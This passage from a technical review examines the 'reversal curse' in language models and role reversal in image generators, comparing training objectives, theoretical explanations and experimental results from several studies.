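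These counts also matter for interpreting SDXL's RoleBench scores, because SDXL rarely drew a proper chase in either direction before training. A picture of a cat and a mouse standing side by side might fit "cat chasing mouse" slightly better than the reverse, and β would then indicate reversed roles even though the picture showed no chase.

### Image models in 2026

No published study appears to have compared how the leading image models of late 2026 handle common and rare roles, so the scores of DALL-E 3 and SDXL are a poor guide to what the newer models can do. Results from related tests are mixed.

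*Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana. When the prompt did not specify positions, GPT-Image put the object mentioned first on the left in about 93% of images. This tendency probably comes from web captions, since the object mentioned first was on the left in 87–89% of the captioned images they examined.

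Word order also affected how accurately the models assigned actions when editing a picture. Given a picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, a model might have to make the dog sleep and the cat jump. GPT-Image assigned the actions correctly 94.4% of the time when the prompt named the left animal first, but 79.6% when it named the right one first. Nano Banana's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.9%. These errors depend on word order, not on which scene is more common. To separate the two effects, a test of rare roles should also include passive prompts, such as "a cat being chased by a mouse".

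Some recent work suggests that image generators can draw both directions of an action when neither is more familiar. *ROLECUE* (2026) uses 192 generated images of a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt, with each playing both roles in actions such as chasing and carrying. Human checkers confirmed the roles in every image. This doesn't show how often the generator succeeds, because people who build a test set can replace failed images before the final check.

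Developers still take precautions with unusual roles. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an image-generating agent whose written instructions for drawing chases forbid reversing the roles and, when a small animal chases a larger one, require that only the target show alarm. *GenOlympiad* (2026) points out that an agent can also turn a difficult request into a plain description of the final picture. A correct image from such a system would not show that the image model had understood the original prompt.

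### Is this the reversal curse?

The reason to treat the two failures as one is that in both, the model's training data shows a relation mostly in one direction, and the model does badly in the other. The contrast between "mouse chasing boy" and "mouse chasing cat" suggests that the common direction interferes with the rarer one, and the side effect on "cheese chasing mouse" suggests that training can create this interference. Edited language models show similar competition when they revert to the fact that an edit was meant to replace.

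One objection is that an image model does not have to recall who is chasing whom, because the prompt includes that information. Language models that could not reverse a fact from memory did so almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, whereas image models make role errors even when the roles are in the prompt. Drawing the scene may still take stored knowledge, such as what a mouse looks like when it chases something, but a model that can draw a mouse chasing a boy already has that knowledge.

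The two failures also differ in logic. The two statements about Tom Cruise and his mother express the same fact, while "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" describe different events. The converse of "a cat chasing a mouse" is "a mouse being chased by a cat", which calls for the same picture. A model that also draws a cat chasing a mouse when asked for a mouse chasing a cat has treated different events as the same, rather than failed to infer a converse. This resembles over-reversal, except that the model's errors favor the familiar scene.

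The objections are more convincing. Reversed roles are a directional failure, but their closest counterpart in text is the failure found in ConvRe, where models read an explicit definition of a relation and still answered according to its usual meaning. Researchers could test the role of training data more cleanly with invented creatures. They could train one copy of a model on pictures of creature A chasing creature B, and another on pictures of each creature chasing and fleeing from other animals, then ask both copies for a picture of B chasing A. If only the first copy drew A chasing B, the one-sided training would be the likely cause.

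## Training objectives that look in both directions

A left-to-right model trained on "A is the mother of B" practices producing B after seeing A, but never A after seeing B. If this is why it fails on "Who is the mother of B?", an objective that makes the model produce A from B should remove the failure. Researchers have tried several:

| Objective | What the model sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
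| Next-token prediction | A is the mother of | B |
| Masked prediction | ? is the mother of B | A |
| Blank-filling | ? is the mother of B | A, one token after another |
| Reverse training | B of mother the is | A |
| Masked diffusion | The sentence with any share of it hidden | Every hidden token |

The middle rows show only the case that helps with the backward question. Masked prediction and blank-filling hide parts of the text at random, so at other times the model is given A and restores B. Reverse training keeps the original sentence alongside the reversed one.

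### BERT and a true-or-false test

BERT initially seemed to avoid the reversal curse. In *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and Wang (2023) fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities and reported about 99% accuracy in the reverse direction, compared with almost zero for GPT-3.

However, BERT only had to label sentences pairing a name with a description as true or false, not produce a name, so guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers made the false sentences by replacing the 30 celebrities' names with 30 new ones, which seem to have appeared only in false sentences, in both training and testing. BERT could therefore have got every answer right by remembering which names were fake, without learning who did what. It used a similar shortcut on another task in the study, about mutual friends, where it tended to accept sentences that repeated familiar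 names and reject those with new ones.

Later work gives better evidence for masked prediction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues had a larger version of BERT fill in the missing celebrity, it got 86.4% of the names right on facts it had seen in only one order.

### Blank-filling in GLM

GLM reads the text on both sides of a gap, as BERT does, but fills the gap one token at a time. It can also learn by ordinary next-token prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) could therefore compare the two objectives in the same model. The table gives the percentage of exact answers about invented celebrities whose names came first in training.

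| Model | Objective in fine-tuning | Forward (description) | Backward (name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM 2B | Blank-filling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM 10B | Blank-filling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 7B | Adapted blank-filling | 69.7 | 68.3 |

The two versions of GLM differed only in their training objective, so this is good evidence that the objective matters. The last row shows that the benefit does not depend on looking ahead at test time. Lv and colleagues let Llama attend to later tokens while it learned to restore hidden ones, but tested it with the usual left-to-right attention.

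Blank-filling failed when the backward answer was a description. When descriptions had come first in training, no model reproduced more than 1.7% of them exactly from the names. The same models reproduced about two-thirds of the descriptions when names had come first, so the strictness of exact matching on long answers does not fully explain the low scores. Lv and colleagues suggest that the models treat a person as fitting many possible descriptions, and so do not produce the right one.

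### Training on reversed text

Reverse training keeps next-token prediction and changes the text instead. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both as written and backwards. They tried reversing single tokens and three larger units:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise |
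| Words reversed | Cruise Tom of mother the is Pfeiffer Lee Mary |
| Words reversed, names kept whole | Tom Cruise of mother the is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Random segments reversed | of Tom Cruise / is the mother / Mary Lee Pfeiffer |

The table shows how well Llama 2 7B recalled the invented celebrities after fine-tuning, as percentages. The random segments were up to 25 tokens long.

| Fine-tuning text | Name first, forward | Name first, backward | Description first, forward | Description first, backward |
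|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 80.3 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| With names kept whole | 79.0 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 6.0 |
| With random segments | 78.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Keeping names whole taught the model to produce names but not descriptions, whose words were still in reverse order. Longer segments preserved the word order within many descriptions, and the model could then recall 70% of them. This casts some doubt on Lv and colleagues' explanation, because a name fits the same number of descriptions however the text is divided.

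The models learned surprisingly narrow skills. Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies, each giving the person's name and then six details. When the reversed text kept names whole, a model recovered 99.0% of full names from all six details but none from the birth date alone. The reversed biographies had given it practice at predicting a name from all the details together. When asked for just the last name, the same model was right only 0.3% of the time, since it had always produced the first name before the last. When the reversal also changed the word order within names, the model gave 99.3% of last names but no full names.

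Reversing text during pretraining helped much less. A model with 1.4 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens in each direction. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten tries, it named the celebrity at least once in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. The model trained in both directions also had a lower average score on general benchmarks, 47.6% compared with 49.4%.

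### Masked diffusion and the position of the gap

Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, train on texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens hidden. To generate text, they start with all tokens hidden and restore them in steps.

The varying share matters for long names. Training on the full backward question requires an example in which all of "Tom Cruise" is visible and all of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is hidden. Suppose these names take two and three tokens. If training hides each token with probability t, such an example occurs with probability t³(1 − t)². Averaged over all values of t, this is 1 in 60. With a fixed share of 15%, as in BERT, it is about 1 in 410. This may partly explain why the small model with a fixed share learned so little from Wikipedia.

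Jeon and colleagues point out that training a model to fill in hidden names does not fully explain its success on backward questions. By completing "? is the mother of B", the model learns to name the mother when the gap comes before B, but in "B's mother is ?" the gap comes after B. Their theory explains how learning to fill the first gap can help with the second.

The theory describes a network with one attention layer. Each visible token adds something to the score of every candidate for the gap. If the gap is at position i and B is at position j, B adds this much to the score of A:

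α_ij × Y_AB

Y_AB measures how strongly B points to A, and α_ij is the share of the gap's attention that goes to B. Suppose Y_AB is 6, and 60% of the gap's attention goes to B when the gap comes before B, but 40% when it comes after. B then adds 3.6 to A's score in the first order and 2.4 in the second. The crucial assumption is that position affects α but not Y. This holds in the one-layer network if it uses a relative position encoding such as RoPE, which LLaDA and Dream use.

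Jeon and colleagues prove that a training step on "? is the mother of B" raises Y_AB and lowers the corresponding number for every wrong candidate. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores for B in the two orders are positively correlated on average. Attention compares a query vector from the gap with a key vector from B, and RoPE rotates both in two-dimensional blocks. The proof assumes that:

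- the query follows a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction;
- the blocks of the key vary independently and by equal amounts in total;
- each block of the key varies at least as much along the query as across it;
- B is equally far from the gap in both orders.

The average correlation is then at least 0.337 for distances up to 50 tokens and three common vector sizes. Jeon and colleagues call the assumptions about the vectors an idealization that they have not shown to hold for practical models.

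Their final result concerns the losses L₁ and L₂ for the two positions of the gap. With gradients taken over the numbers Y that belong to B:

⟨∇L₁, ∇L₂⟩ = α₁α₂⟨p₁ − e_A, p₂ − e_A⟩ > 0

Here p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities, and e_A is the correct answer, with 1 for A and 0 for everything else. In both orders the model gives A too little probability and the other candidates too much, so the two corrections point in broadly the same direction. A small step that improves one order also improves the other. But in a left-to-right network, training on the sentence raises Y_BA and leaves all of B's numbers unchanged.

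The result covers one small step in one part of a one-layer network, so it cannot predict a final score. But the one-layer networks that Jeon and colleagues trained behaved much as the theory suggests. The table gives their accuracy on ten-token sequences with three ways of encoding position.

| Position encoding | Gap before B, as in training | Gap after B |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 |
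| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| Learned absolute | 98.3 | 11.5 |

ALiBi did best, and its correlation between the two orders is exactly 1 in theory. Absolute encodings, which mix position into Y, did worst. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 99.8% in its training order and 0% in the other.

The theory leaves out the meaning of the relation, so Y_AB supports A just as much in "B is the mother of ?", where A is wrong. Something else must prevent this over-reversal in real models, because Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" with words hidden never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

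### LLaDA's backward score of about 45%

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA, Dream and, for comparison, the autoregressive Qwen2.5 on facts in a single order.

| Order in training | LLaDA 8B, forward | LLaDA 8B, backward | Dream 7B, forward | Dream 7B, backward | Qwen2.5 7B, forward | Qwen2.5 7B, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 76.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 89.9 | 0.5 |
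| Child, then parent | 87.7 | 43.7 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| T-REx facts | 92.3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 35.0 | 89.8 | 2.3 |

*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested OLMo 2) reports nearly the same result for LLaDA as Jeon and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion. After training on 1,513 statements like "Cruise's parent is Pfeiffer", LLaDA scored 92.0% forward and 46.7% backward. Both conclusions are fair, because they use different comparisons. Jeon and colleagues call such a backward score a mitigation of the curse, because autoregressive models score almost nothing. *DiffER* concludes that the curse persists, because the backward score is only half the forward score.

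The results for the other wordings suggest that direction is only part of the problem:

| | Gives Cruise (forward) | Gives Pfeiffer (backward) |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation word | Who is Cruise's parent? 92.0% | Whose parent is Pfeiffer? 24.9% |
| Converse word | Whose child is Cruise? 24.5% | Who is Pfeiffer's child? 46.7% |

LLaDA did as badly on "Whose child is Cruise?" as on the worse of the two backward questions, even though it runs in the trained direction. Another copy of LLaDA, fine-tuned on "Cruise is whose child?", correctly answered 83.3% of questions in that form but only about 6% of those like "Who is Cruise's parent?", which have the same answer. LLaDA's accuracy seems to depend on the form of the question, whereas small autoregressive models trained on invented families had handled a change of word much better than a change of order.

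The directional failure is clearer with companies and their chief executives. After learning to name a company's CEO, LLaDA was right 83.7% of the time when the question used the trained wording and 77.8% of the time when it used another wording. It was right less than 0.4% of the time when asked which company a given CEO runs.

LLaDA's training procedure may be to blame. The model was trained for 3 passes over the statements, with tokens hidden anywhere, and then for 50 passes over questions, with only the answers hidden. The longer stage trained only one direction, although the model's design allows both. In the company experiment, the training questions also never had a company as the answer. Zhu and colleagues found no comparable failure in diffusion models trained on their invented data, which also suggests that masked diffusion is not the cause.

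He and colleagues attribute the failures to three causes instead. "Entity fragmentation" means the model restores a name in pieces and gets it wrong, as in "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". Such errors made up 27% of the total. "Data asymmetry" means the training text gives facts in only one order, and "relation sparsity" means it rarely shows how words like "parent" and "child" are connected.

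Their error analysis is weak evidence for the last two causes. It attributes answers to data asymmetry if they repeat the name in the question, and to relation sparsity if they contain neither that name nor the correct one. Both kinds of answer could have other causes. One question asked for Johnny Depp's child, and LLaDA answered "Betty Sue Palmer", which the paper calls an unrelated name. Palmer was Depp's mother, so LLaDA had apparently given the forward answer despite the word "child" in the question.

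The remedies also had little effect on the backward score:

| Training | Who is Pfeiffer's child? |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Hiding names only as a whole | 48.8% |
| Adding reversed facts for 200 pairs | 47.8% |
| Adding practice with converse words for 200 pairs | 49.2% |
| All three | 49.8% |

If fragmentation were the main problem, hiding names only as a whole should have helped a great deal. In the Pfeiffer and Cruise example, it raises the share of useful practice from 1 in 60 to 1 in 6. But it was used only in the short first stage, which may have limited its effect. All three remedies together raised the backward score on the company questions from 0.3% to 2.9%.

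### One shared fact or two entries

The editing experiments suggested, but did not prove, that a model stores a fact as two entries, one leading from A to B and the other from B to A, rather than as one record it can reach from either name.

The mechanism that Jeon and colleagues propose has two entries in this sense, although they describe it as shared storage. Y_AB leads from B to A and Y_BA from A to B, and a training step that hides A changes only Y_AB. The two positions of the gap share the link from B to A.

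Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a fact shared by both directions of a relation by controlling which words a model had to predict. They used masked prediction and, for left-to-right models, a method in which the model reads "? is the mother of B" and then generates "A is the mother of B", so it predicts A after seeing B. The training data stated many facts in both orders, and the test covered the rest. The last column gives the results when A was always visible, so the model never had to predict it.

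| Data | Masked prediction | Masked copy, then full sentence | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The score of zero for celebrities is ambiguous, because a model that was never trained to restore a name may be unable to produce it at all. The zero for abstract symbols is more informative. That dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, so an entity that is A in some facts is presumably B in others, and the model would have been trained to produce it.

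The opposite experiment produced the curse in the other direction. A masked model trained to restore A and the relation, but never B, scored 0% on "A is the mother of ?", even though it had read every sentence in that order and had used B to predict A. Directional failures therefore do not require left-to-right reading.

Training models to predict A was necessary but not always sufficient. With masked prediction on the abstract data, only models trained to restore both A and B succeeded reliably. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which learning to fill a gap before B should also help fill a gap after it.

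Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activity inside each model just before it produced B from A and just before it produced A from B. The two patterns differed greatly, and in the masked models they differed about as much as the patterns for unrelated facts. A linear classifier also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. These results fit the idea that the model stores a fact and its reverse as two entries, but they are weaker evidence than the zeros. The model is about to produce different words in each case, so its activity might differ even if it used a single entry. The classifier could also have missed a nonlinear connection.

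Guo and colleagues traced the process in LLaDA by hiding a name and restoring parts of the network's activity until the answer returned. In the first layer, attention carries the wording of the relation to the visible name. The next eight layers use the name and relation together to look up the fact, so the lookup starts at whichever name the question gives, A or B. As with the edits, however, both lookups could still reach the same stored fact.

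A better test would be to train a masked model to predict both names for most facts, but only B for the rest. If the model stores each fact as a single record that serves both directions, it should also predict A for the rest. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran much the same test on ordinary left-to-right models. Their training data stated many facts in both orders, and the models scored close to zero when tested on the reverse of the others. Small models with a bilinear structure have passed a similar test, so even a left-to-right network can store facts in a shared record.

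Deleting a fact could also distinguish between the two explanations. A tester could train a model to forget who A's child is and then ask it who B's mother is. If the model stores one record for both directions, it should lose both answers, provided that it has lost the fact and not just learned not to output it. A tester could also measure capacity. If each direction needs its own entry, a model that learns facts in both directions should run out of room after about half as many facts as a model that learns them in one.

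## Explanations of the asymmetry and what they predict

If a model stores each direction of a fact separately, explaining the reversal curse means explaining why learning one direction doesn't teach it the other. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's weights, the predictions it is trained to make, how it represents people and things, and what answering in the reverse direction requires.

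### Weights that run one way

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, argue from the weights. (They are not the group that trained models on invented families in 2026.) Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights that make B likely after A are not the weights that make A likely after B.
2. Training on "A, then B" changes only the weights that lead from A.
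3. Therefore, this training does not make A more likely after B.

A toy model with four tokens, A to D, shows how this works. It has one weight for each ordered pair, so W_AB is the score of B as the next token after A, and W_BA is the score of A after B. The probabilities are:

P(y | x) = exp(W_xy) / (exp(W_xA) + exp(W_xB) + exp(W_xC) + exp(W_xD))

Training on "A, then B" lowers the loss −log P(B | A). With learning rate η, one step changes the weights by these amounts:

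- W_AB rises by η × (1 − P(B | A)).
- Every other weight from A, such as W_AC, falls by η × P(C | A).
- The weights from B do not change, because none of them appears in the formula for P(B | A).

If all the weights start at zero and η is 1, training goes like this:

| Steps | W_AB | W_BA | Probability of B after A | Probability of A after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 48% | 25% |
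| 2 | 1.27 | 0 | 65% | 25% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0 | 99% | 25% |

The model learns the fact almost perfectly in one direction but does no better than chance among four tokens in the other. This matches the 2023 result that a celebrity's correct name was no more probable than a random name.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer. As training continues, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, but the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. This holds even if the training data includes other pairs in both orders. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that training adjusts the token-to-token weights directly, and that each entity and each relation is a single token.

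A less obvious simplification is that the next token in the one-layer model depends only on the entity, not on the relation, so "A's husband is" and "A's wife is" would get the same continuation. Such a model could not apply a rule about converses, whatever its training data contained. The proof explains why a fact does not reverse by default, but it does not show whether a network that uses the relation could learn to reverse it.

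Their experiment on a 24-layer network is therefore important. They trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order, and it did no better than chance on the missing orders. However, each entity in those 60 pairs appeared in only one training sentence. The network never had to predict the first entity or read anything after the second, so it had little opportunity to learn how to handle either one in the other position.

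The same reasoning applies to chains of facts. Training on "A, then B" and "B, then C" raises W_AB and W_BC but not W_AC, so the one-layer model has to write out B to get from A to C.

### When tokens share representations

Real networks represent tokens as vectors rather than giving each pair of tokens an independent weight, so training on one pair can affect others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also analyze a bilinear model, in which the score of y after x is xᵀΘy and Θ is a matrix of weights.

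Let a and b be the vectors of A and B, each of length one. Ignoring the smaller corrections for wrong answers, training on "A, then B" adds a multiple of abᵀ to Θ. The score of any candidate v after B then changes in proportion to

bᵀ(abᵀ)v = (a·b)(b·v)

If a·b is 0.1, each unit added to the score of B after A adds only 0.01 to the score of A after B, but 0.1 to the score of B after B. This kind of overlap therefore favors repeating B over answering A.

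In a space with many dimensions, random vectors barely overlap. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that the losses then satisfy

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

where ε can be closer to zero the more dimensions the vectors have. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its initial value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of what it was.

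Sharing can help if it involves the relations too. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* analyzes a one-layer transformer in which the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband", and the weight matrix is the product of two matrices that training adjusts separately. In this setup, gradient descent tends towards a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few patterns can generate all the entries.

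A matrix with just four entries shows why that matters. Suppose that the training data fixes three of them, and compare the norm when the score of A after B is 0 and when it is 1:

| Training data | A after A | B after A | B after B | Norm if A after B is 0 | Norm if A after B is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| With "A is A" and "B is B" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.00 |

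With only the forward fact, the smallest-norm solution leaves the reverse entry empty. Once the identity statements are added, filling that entry gives a smaller norm than leaving it empty, even though those statements contain no information about who is married to whom. This example leaves out the relation vectors. The paper proves corresponding results for its one-layer transformer, and a model trained on ten pairs learned to reverse all of them.

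The method worked less well in the pretrained model, which learned to reverse only about half of the marriages. Accuracy depended on the length of the names, and was nearly 100% with single-token numbers as "names" but only 10% with three-token names. It also depended on the wording of the identity statements. With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the marriages, and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

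A bilinear network can handle converses more directly. If it scores a fact as sᵀMo, where s and o are the subject and object vectors and M is the relation's matrix, it can score the converse with the transposed matrix, because oᵀMᵀs is the same number. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* estimated these matrices from the middle layers of its small models. The transposed matrix for "husband" identified wives with high accuracy in a model that had learned to infer reversed facts, but not in a model with the reversal curse.

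Weight asymmetry therefore explains the default behavior well, but left-to-right training does not make the asymmetry inevitable. As with the bilinear models, the pretrained model's success depended on the strength of weight decay. It reversed 12% of marriages with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

### Learning only the predictions that training requires

*The Factorization Curse* finds the cause in the training objective, to which Lv and colleagues had already partly attributed the curse in 2023. A text of two tokens has two factorizations, and the rules of probability make them equal:

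P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

The probability of a two-token text can be written as P(x₁)P(x₂ | x₁) or as P(x₂)P(x₁ | x₂). Left-to-right training fits the first product. The second is mathematically equal, but the network calculates P(x₁ | x₂) separately, with x₂ as its input, and training does not enforce the equality. A text of ten tokens can be predicted in 3,628,800 different orders, and left-to-right training covers only one of them. A model has the "factorization curse" if the probability it assigns to a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens.

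The argument's premise is that a model learns only the conditional predictions it makes in training. Left-to-right training never requires the model to predict an earlier item from a later one, but a backward question does. The model should therefore fail on backward questions, whatever the relation.

Unlike the argument from weights, this one predicts which changes to training will help. Reversing a text token by token should not help with names of several tokens, because the model would train on each name with its tokens in reverse order. In a test on invented pairs of a key and a value, each two tokens long, a left-to-right model produced every value from its key but no key from its value. Token-by-token reversal left the backward score at zero. A model trained to restore hidden tokens, whatever share of them was hidden, scored 100% in both directions.

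They also checked whether models had merely learned to swap the items. In a chain such as "A → B → C", the correct answer from B is C in one direction and A in the other. When the training text reversed the order of the items without marking the reversal, a left-to-right model scored 54% forward and 53% backward, and 44% of its answers followed the relation the wrong way. With markers around the reversed text, it made no such errors. Training on reversed text can therefore cause a model that previously failed to reverse relations to reverse them when it shouldn't.

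The argument also applies to some failures that don't involve converse relations. In one task, the prompt describes a graph with paths leading out from a central node, and the model has to write out the path to a given endpoint. During training, a left-to-right model can predict most nodes by following the link from the previous one, so it learns little about choosing the first step based on the endpoint. It scored 50%, no better than choosing a path at random, while the model trained to restore hidden tokens scored 100%.

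The first premise is false if taken strictly, because the small bilinear models and the models trained on identity statements gave backward answers they had never practiced. The premise is also vague about whether practice with a gap before B counts as practice with a gap after it. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on facts in one order, the correct answers to questions in the other order steadily became more probable. The argument needs a theory of how practice transfers, such as theirs, to predict how much asymmetry will remain.

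### One concept in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, ask why a left-to-right model does not learn the general rule from the many facts that appear in both directions in its training data. They connect the curse to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept.

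Their explanation rests on two conjectures. The first, inconsistency, is that a transformer represents a person differently as the subject it reads, in its lower layers, and as the object it is about to output, in its upper layers. If so, it cannot easily link "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" to the same two people, and has no basis for learning a general rule. The second, entanglement, is that learning about one person disturbs the representations of others with similar names.

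They show how entanglement could arise in a single layer. Let α and β be the patterns of activity that two names produce, and let a and b be the resulting representations of the two people. A training step with learning rate η changes a by

Δa = −η(α·α)∇ₐL − η(α·β)∇_bL

where ∇ₐL and ∇_bL are the gradients of the loss for each representation. If both patterns have length one and α·β is 0.3, then 30% of the correction meant for b also goes into a.

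To remove both problems, Wang and Sun first represented each entity with a single symbol instead of a name made of smaller parts. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on six pairs of inverse relations. The training data gave every fact in both directions for one set of entities and in only one direction for another set, and they tested the models on the missing direction. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the correct answer, where 1 is perfect.

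| Layers | 2,500 entities with both directions | 50,000 entities | 100,000 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

This is strong evidence that a left-to-right transformer can learn to reverse facts. But when the researchers gave the entities two-token names, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0.0% for every version of the network they tried.

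The architecture that succeeded with names is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts representations instead of words. A "recognition module" turns the names of both subjects and objects into vectors, so an entity has a consistent representation in both roles. A "semantic module" then uses the subject and relation to predict the object's vector. Training pushes this prediction to be closer to the correct entity's vector than to those of other entities in the batch.

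This network could reverse facts, but it did so less well when it had more layers or when more entities shared a first or last name. With 20 entities sharing each name, some deeper versions scored close to zero. Widening the network helped a little. Replacing the recognition module with a memory layer, which gives each name its own slot, helped much more, even compared with a standard module of about the same size. The memory layer did not help a network that still predicted words, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle.

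Wang and Sun acknowledge that they designed much of the solution by hand. The network has to be given the point where each name ends, and one slot per name would be a problem for a city with two names, such as Mumbai (also called Bombay). The network also ranks the vectors of known entities instead of writing out a name, which is easier than the task GPT-3 failed in 2023.

Their success with single symbols is hard to reconcile with two other experiments. The 24-layer network of Zhu, Huang and colleagues also used one symbol per entity but did no better than chance, possibly because each test entity appeared in only one position. In Wang and Sun's data, nearly all the test entities must have appeared in both positions, since each took part in six facts with randomly chosen directions. But position cannot be the whole explanation, because the left-to-right models of Coda-Forno and colleagues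 still failed on abstract symbols when the training data lacked the reverse of only 200 facts. Wang and Sun also used more entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best test score reached during training. Varying these conditions one at a time would show which are necessary for success.

### Three requirements for a backward answer

*Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes three factors: how well the model knows the fact, how strongly it links the two entities, and whether it can infer the converse relation. If a backward answer requires all three, a model will fail when any one is missing.

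The experiments on invented facts suggest that the missing factor is usually the link from B back to A. Models could give nearly every name in the trained order and none in reverse, so poor knowledge of the fact was not the problem. Models trained on invented families could usually infer converses when the names stayed in order, so the converse was not the main problem either. But identifying the missing link does not explain why it is missing, which is what the other explanations are meant to do.

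The three factors are more useful for real facts, where several things can go wrong at once. For example, a model may recall an obscure fact poorly in either direction.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations make similar predictions about invented facts, so other cases are better for comparing them. The table shows what each predicts for an ordinary left-to-right model that has been given a relation in only one direction. In the third row, the fact or definition is in the prompt.

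| Case | Weight asymmetry | Factorization | Binding | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric relations | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure if the link back is weak, but less often than with a converse word |
| Previous line of a text | Failure | Failure | Unclear | Failure if the link back is weak |
| Converse defined in the prompt | None | None | None | Failure if the model cannot infer the converse |
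| Name from image, then image from name | Failure | Failure | Failure unless both share a representation | Failure if the link back is weak |

For symmetric relations, the evidence favors the explanations in which only order matters. In the tests on invented families, having to infer a converse word made little difference. The evidence from real marriages is less clear, because fame also affects the results.

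Factorization explains recited text best, because left-to-right models that have memorized a text well still fail to recite it backwards, while LLaDA, which is trained to predict text in many orders, had only a small gap between the two directions. Binding is harder to apply, because a line of verse is not obviously a concept with two roles. One test would be to give each line its own symbol and train a network like Wang and Sun's on thousands of lists, some recited in both directions and some only forwards. If the network could then recite the forward-only lists backwards, binding would be a plausible explanation for text too.

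Most of the theories are about stored facts, so they don't cover a converse defined in the prompt. An inability to infer converses could explain GPT-4's chance-level score on reversed definitions of "relation R", but not the scores far below chance with familiar relation names. Those scores require a separate explanation, such as a failure to override the usual meaning of the words.

All four explanations allow for a reversal curse between images and names, but researchers have not yet tested this cleanly. Factorization also predicts modal aphasia, in which a model can draw people from their names but fails to describe them, although nothing is reversed in that case. The binding explanation would need to be extended from subjects and objects to pictures and words.

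The simplest form of weight asymmetry, in which training in one direction changes nothing needed for the other, cannot explain why some models learned to name a color faster after learning to draw it. Shared representations could explain this, but not why learning to name a color gave no similar help with drawing it.

None of the four theories covers two other failures. A model may answer multiple-choice questions wrongly about people it can name unaided, and these errors seem to come from the bias towards starting from names. Image generators may also reverse roles that the prompt already gives.
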